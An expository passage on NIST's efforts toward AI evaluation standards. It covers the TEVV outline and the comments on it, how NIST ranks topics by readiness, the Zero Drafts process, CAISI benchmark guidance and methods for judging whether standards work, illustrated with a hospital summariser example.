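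The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, such as a bell-curve distribution, that evaluators can only partly check. The method also does not establish that a benchmark measures the right thing.

### Questions that statistics leaves open

CAISI staff treat that problem as unsolved. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", which is close to Dunietz's 2020 complaint. They ask how designers can establish construct validity, how well general problem-solving scores predict performance on a specific task, and how well pre-deployment tests predict what happens after deployment. They also ask when evaluators can rely on one AI system to grade another.

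They also ask about baselines. The hospital can't judge the summariser's 78% without knowing how often its doctors' own summaries get the treatment right. If the doctors manage 95%, the summariser is worse, and if they manage 70%, it might be better, depending on which errors each makes.

### Objections to the outline

Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million public AI models, objected in its submission that NIST had framed evaluation only as TEVV. It listed other kinds of evaluation, including benchmarking, measurement of underlying abilities, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The dispute is partly about labels, because the outline's definition of evaluation allows qualitative methods. NIST gives the example of interviewing users and then benchmarking a system against their needs. Exploratory testing fits the definition less well, because the definition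 requires criteria and the purpose of exploratory testing is to find problems that people don't yet have criteria for.

Hugging Face also asked for a section on measurement science that would cover construct validity and the consistency of repeated tests, with accepted thresholds for both. Such thresholds would be hard to reconcile with NIST's decision not to prescribe methods. The outline marks types of validity and reliability for particular attention, but so far it contains only headings.

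Hugging Face's point about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, concerns a larger gap in the outline, which mentions the subject only briefly in its plans for the appendices. Hugging Face cited analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions were retrievable from public sources and performance fell by 15% without the leak. If that drop applies only to the affected questions, as it presumably does, the overall score would change by about half a point, less than the sampling error in most of the examples above. Leaks can be far more extensive on old and popular benchmarks. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation addresses the risk by keeping its datasets from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

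The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, contrasted a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays with a general-purpose model in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Evaluators can specify the diagnostic program's inputs, outputs and risks fairly easily, but they can't list in advance everything the general-purpose model might do. The Forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models. It also noted that NIST's outline never defines "model" and "system", although the outline's security example depends on the difference. NIST could easily fix the definitions, but writing criteria for unforeseen abilities is a research problem.

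The Leadership Conference's *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025) argued that the outline fell short on civil rights. The outline's list of typical concerns includes security, privacy and performance but not discrimination. Small samples make the omission more serious. If only 20 of the hospital's 198 histories came from patients who needed an interpreter, a score of 78% for that group would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The hospital could miss a large disparity unless it planned from the start to sample more of those patients.

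The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made eight recommendations. One was continuous monitoring after deployment, which the outline already partly covers by providing for re-evaluation. The outline does not yet include the fuller treatment the Chamber requested of AI agents, which can act without human oversight. The Chamber also wanted adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a system fail, to be a core part of the standard, but NIST had planned to leave most individual methods to an appendix because they are changing quickly.

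The Chamber has a good case here, because average scores are a poor guide to security. Suppose a tester tries 198 randomly chosen attacks on the summariser and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since 0.985 to the power of 198 is about 0.05. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the random sample doesn't represent what the hospital would face.

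## How NIST turns measurement research into AI standards

NIST's decision to keep most test methods out of the main text of its TEVV outline fits a warning that Dunietz and colleagues had given a year earlier. They wrote in the July 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards that a standard written ahead of the underlying science could prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Companies would probably ignore such a standard if it was voluntary, and if a government made it compulsory, it could hold back innovation with little benefit.

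Standards can also come too late. A standard is no use once the technology has moved on, and by then the leading companies may have built so much around their own methods that nobody adopts a common one. The plan says that existing standards processes might well struggle to keep up with AI. It suggests easing the problem with guidelines and technical reports, which take less time because they prescribe less and need less thorough agreement. These can later form the basis of a standard.

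### Which topics are ready

Topics were ranked by four criteria: whether experts widely recognise a well-defined need for an international standard, whether worldwide participation would improve it, whether having it soon would make a real difference, and whether enough scientific work exists, or is within reach, to make it technically sound. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, supported prioritising topics with a scientific basis.

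NIST showed the resulting three tiers again in the March 2026 webinar. The slides are unsigned, so they are evidence of ITL's view rather than Dunietz's in particular.

| Tier | Examples on the 2026 slide | Reasons in the 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; TEVV methods and metrics; security and privacy; transparency between those who build AI and those who use it | At least one part of each topic has a strong scientific basis. |
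| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy use; conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a standard); test datasets | Researchers lack a common way to measure energy use. The other two depend on standards that have to come first. |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability; explainability; the design of human-AI interaction for decisions | Researchers have many techniques for explaining AI decisions, but little evidence of what each is useful for. |

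Test datasets are in the middle tier because people first have to agree on what to test and how. In 2020 Dunietz had asked individual test designers to work in the same order.

The ranking has a weakness by the standards of metrology, because the authors applied their criteria by judgement, with no scale or threshold for any of them. They never defined readiness in measurable terms, and they acknowledged that the field needed a more rigorous way to assess it. Until someone develops one, experts who disagree about a topic's tier have no agreed evidence to settle the disagreement.

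### From a topic to a proposal

In his July 2026 slides, Dunietz gave two reasons for the Zero Drafts project. People who work on AI standards had repeatedly told NIST that they needed some standards as soon as possible, and that the work needed expertise from many more kinds of people and places. These needs are hard to meet together, since a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST's answer is to gather the wider range of views before the committee starts:

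1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose, how broad each should be and what existing work to use.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each chosen topic and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it through further rounds of comment.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

NIST proposed four topics and chose two, testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and the documentation of AI models and datasets, after adjusting them to limit overlap with existing projects. It set aside a map of terms for the parts of AI systems and a text on reducing the risks of synthetic content. People can comment by email or at sessions hosted by outside organisations. NIST also consults its AI consortium and a working group of federal agencies.

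An American proposal to SC 42 goes through INCITS/AI, the committee that decides US positions there. NIST is only one participant in that committee. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so a proposal also needs other countries' support before work begins, and their experts can rewrite it. NIST expects its texts to change at this stage. A civil rights group can therefore influence the proposal by emailing NIST, but it has no say in the standard SC 42 publishes unless it also joins a national committee.

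The documentation draft, which NIST released in July 2026, is further along than the TEVV outline. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists the fields a developer should or could fill in when describing a model or dataset to the public. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that might be the last. Good documentation would help the hospital, since the 2024 plan lists performance test results among the things buyers often need from developers.

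NIST put up the project's web page in March 2025 and took almost 17 months to produce one full draft and one outline. That doesn't prove the project is slow, because what matters is the time it takes to publish a standard, and nobody knows how long the same topics would have taken without NIST's help. But neither text had yet reached the committee stage, which NIST hopes to shorten.

### A ready topic without methods

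The March slide lists "TEVV methods/metrics" among the topics ready for standardization. This appears to contradict NIST's statement that its TEVV draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods", because the field is moving too fast for specific technical rules.

The full text of the 2024 plan removes most of the contradiction. The plan put a topic in the top tier if at least one part of it was ready. For TEVV, according to the plan, existing research gave a good basis for standards on testing for bias and on methods that apply to many kinds of system, such as ways to demonstrate construct validity. The plan says that more study might be needed first on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on measuring a system's effects on people in realistic settings or finding out whether a safeguard works. The slide gives only the topic's name, so a viewer would not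 learn that parts of it were unready.

Even the ready part relied on unfinished research. The examples cited were an SC 42 project on verification and validation, still in development, and NIST AI 200-2, which had not yet been published. NIST first released a document with that number in August 2026, as a draft. CAISI staff have since listed construct validity among their open questions. Psychologists have studied construct validity for decades, so in 2024 the general method was probably ready but its application to language models was not.

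In June 2024, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none dealt with the effects of deployed AI on society. By March 2026, NIST was contributing to SC 42 projects on how dependably AI systems perform, on metrics for language tasks and on a testing series with two parts on red-teaming. The committee had therefore begun to standardize red-teaming, which, according to the plan, might need more research. The research may have matured, or the members may have decided not to wait for it. In its slides, ITL also invites people to form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work", so it evidently thinks some projects start too soon.

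Standardizing concepts and process first is reasonable, but it postpones the main benefit. The plan favoured performance-based standards, which set a result and let organisations choose how to reach it. Such a standard might require a summariser to state the current treatment correctly for 95% of patients. It would work only if everyone counted correct answers the same way and used comparable histories. TEVV standards were expected to supply such metrics, but a framework without methods can't.

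A framework could still help the hospital. Suppose one supplier reports that its summaries name 99% of each patient's drugs, and another that its summaries state the current treatment correctly 78% of the time. Without a framework, both might have advertised their figures as "accuracy". With these descriptions, the hospital still can't tell which product is better, but it can see that the suppliers measured different things and ask the first one for the figure its doctors need.

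Organisations set their own objectives under the framework, so a supplier could choose an easy one, document it perfectly and advertise that it follows the standard. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would find nothing wrong. A hospital buying the product could object that the supplier had not validated it for clinical use, but only if someone there knew enough to ask.

### Where NIST publishes its methods

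NIST puts more detailed advice into guidelines, which it can revise without a standards committee's agreement. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes CAISI's draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI wants evaluators to start by documenting what they intend to measure and how they will use the results, and then to state whether a benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. It also advises caution about giving a model internet access during a test, because the model might look up the answers. This advice again resembles Dunietz's 2020 argument, although it comes from CAISI and not from his group.

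The August draft AI 200-2 sets out the TEVV-Athlon framework, which an organisation uses to design its own assessment in four stages. The assessment consists of test events and tools that produce data on the concepts the organisation cares about. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. NIST will also grade models itself through the AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley reported on in July. The latest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much AI increases what people can do. Measuring this requires comparing people who have the AI with people who don't, so a model's benchmark score is not enough.

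### American leadership and a change of name

According to the 2024 plan, people around the world would adopt a standard more readily if they understood it to be neutral between nations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST 31 actions to lead. In March 2026, ITL's stated goal was to strengthen trust in AI, speed up its adoption and "expand U.S. AI dominance" through measurement science, testing, guidance and standards. NIST also lists the adoption of American AI abroad among CAISI's aims.

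A sound test can be neutral and still help American sales, since foreign buyers have good reason to trust a product that passes it. But buyers have to believe that the test could have shown the American product to be worse than its rivals, which is harder when the institute behind the test names dominance as its goal. The TEVV outline leaves little room for favouritism because it prescribes no particular tests, but the concern would grow if NIST later proposed specific metrics or datasets.

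NIST's change of wording could also complicate its work abroad. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" to 29 September. The next day, NIST made its latest edit to its main page on the subject, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that President Trump called the new term "much more accurate" in December, and that some agencies still used "AI". It also noted that the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Terminology is the first topic in the top tier, and SC 42 has already published a vocabulary for artificial intelligence. American proposals there will presumably have to keep the old term or explain that the new one means the same thing.

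### How to tell whether a standard works

Most standards bodies don't track what happens to their standards after publication. Some can count sales or downloads, but a company can download a document and ignore it. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) proposed evaluating AI standards with the methods economists use to evaluate social programmes. She wrote under an agreement with NIST, and her conclusions are not necessarily NIST's. In an earlier version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, Lane (2024) thanked Dunietz and others for their help.

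Lane begins with a theory of change, an account of how a standard should produce its benefits. Experts contribute time and research, a committee agrees on a text, organisations adopt it, and costs fall or AI systems become more trustworthy. An evaluator needs data on each step to find where a failure occurred. To measure adoption, the evaluator could survey companies or check whether their published reports follow the standard. If few companies have adopted the standard, they may not have heard of it or it may not suit their needs, and these problems have different remedies.

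The evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose that, in a year, serious errors in AI summaries fall from 12% to 7% at hospitals that adopt a TEVV standard. Over the same year they fall from 14% to 10% at hospitals that don't, because the models have improved. The estimated effect of the standard is

(7 − 12) − (10 − 14) = −1 percentage point,

whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with five. Economists call this calculation difference in differences. It allows for the adopters having started with fewer errors, which is likely because careful hospitals are more inclined to adopt a voluntary standard. But it assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, and the careful hospitals might have improved faster anyway.

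Construct validity matters here too, because the evaluator may measure something other than the benefit the standard was supposed to bring. One of Lane's examples is software that combines health records from different sources. If two files each contain one record for each of the same 1,000 patients, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are true matches. A program that never finds a match correctly classifies 99.9% of the pairs but is useless. Lane suggests that a standard could help people explain why their measure suits their purpose. Checking patients' records for misleading information would be a better test of whether that standard worked than collecting accuracy scores.

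Nobody had applied Lane's approach to standards of any kind when she published it. The benefits may take years to appear. She cites research on agriculture in which investments most often took 11 to 20 years to produce benefits, though she thinks AI could be quicker. There may also be too few cases to study, because the Zero Drafts pilot covers two topics. Even if both became standards unusually fast, an evaluator would struggle to tell whether the cause was NIST's process or the choice of easy topics.

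Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, which is still possible for TEVV. The 2025 review by Bean and colleagues provides part of a baseline, because it counted how many benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity and how many dealt with uncertainty. Somebody could repeat the count a few years after a TEVV standard appears. A rise would be only weak evidence that the standard had worked, since researchers might have been following CAISI's guidelines or the review's recommendations instead.
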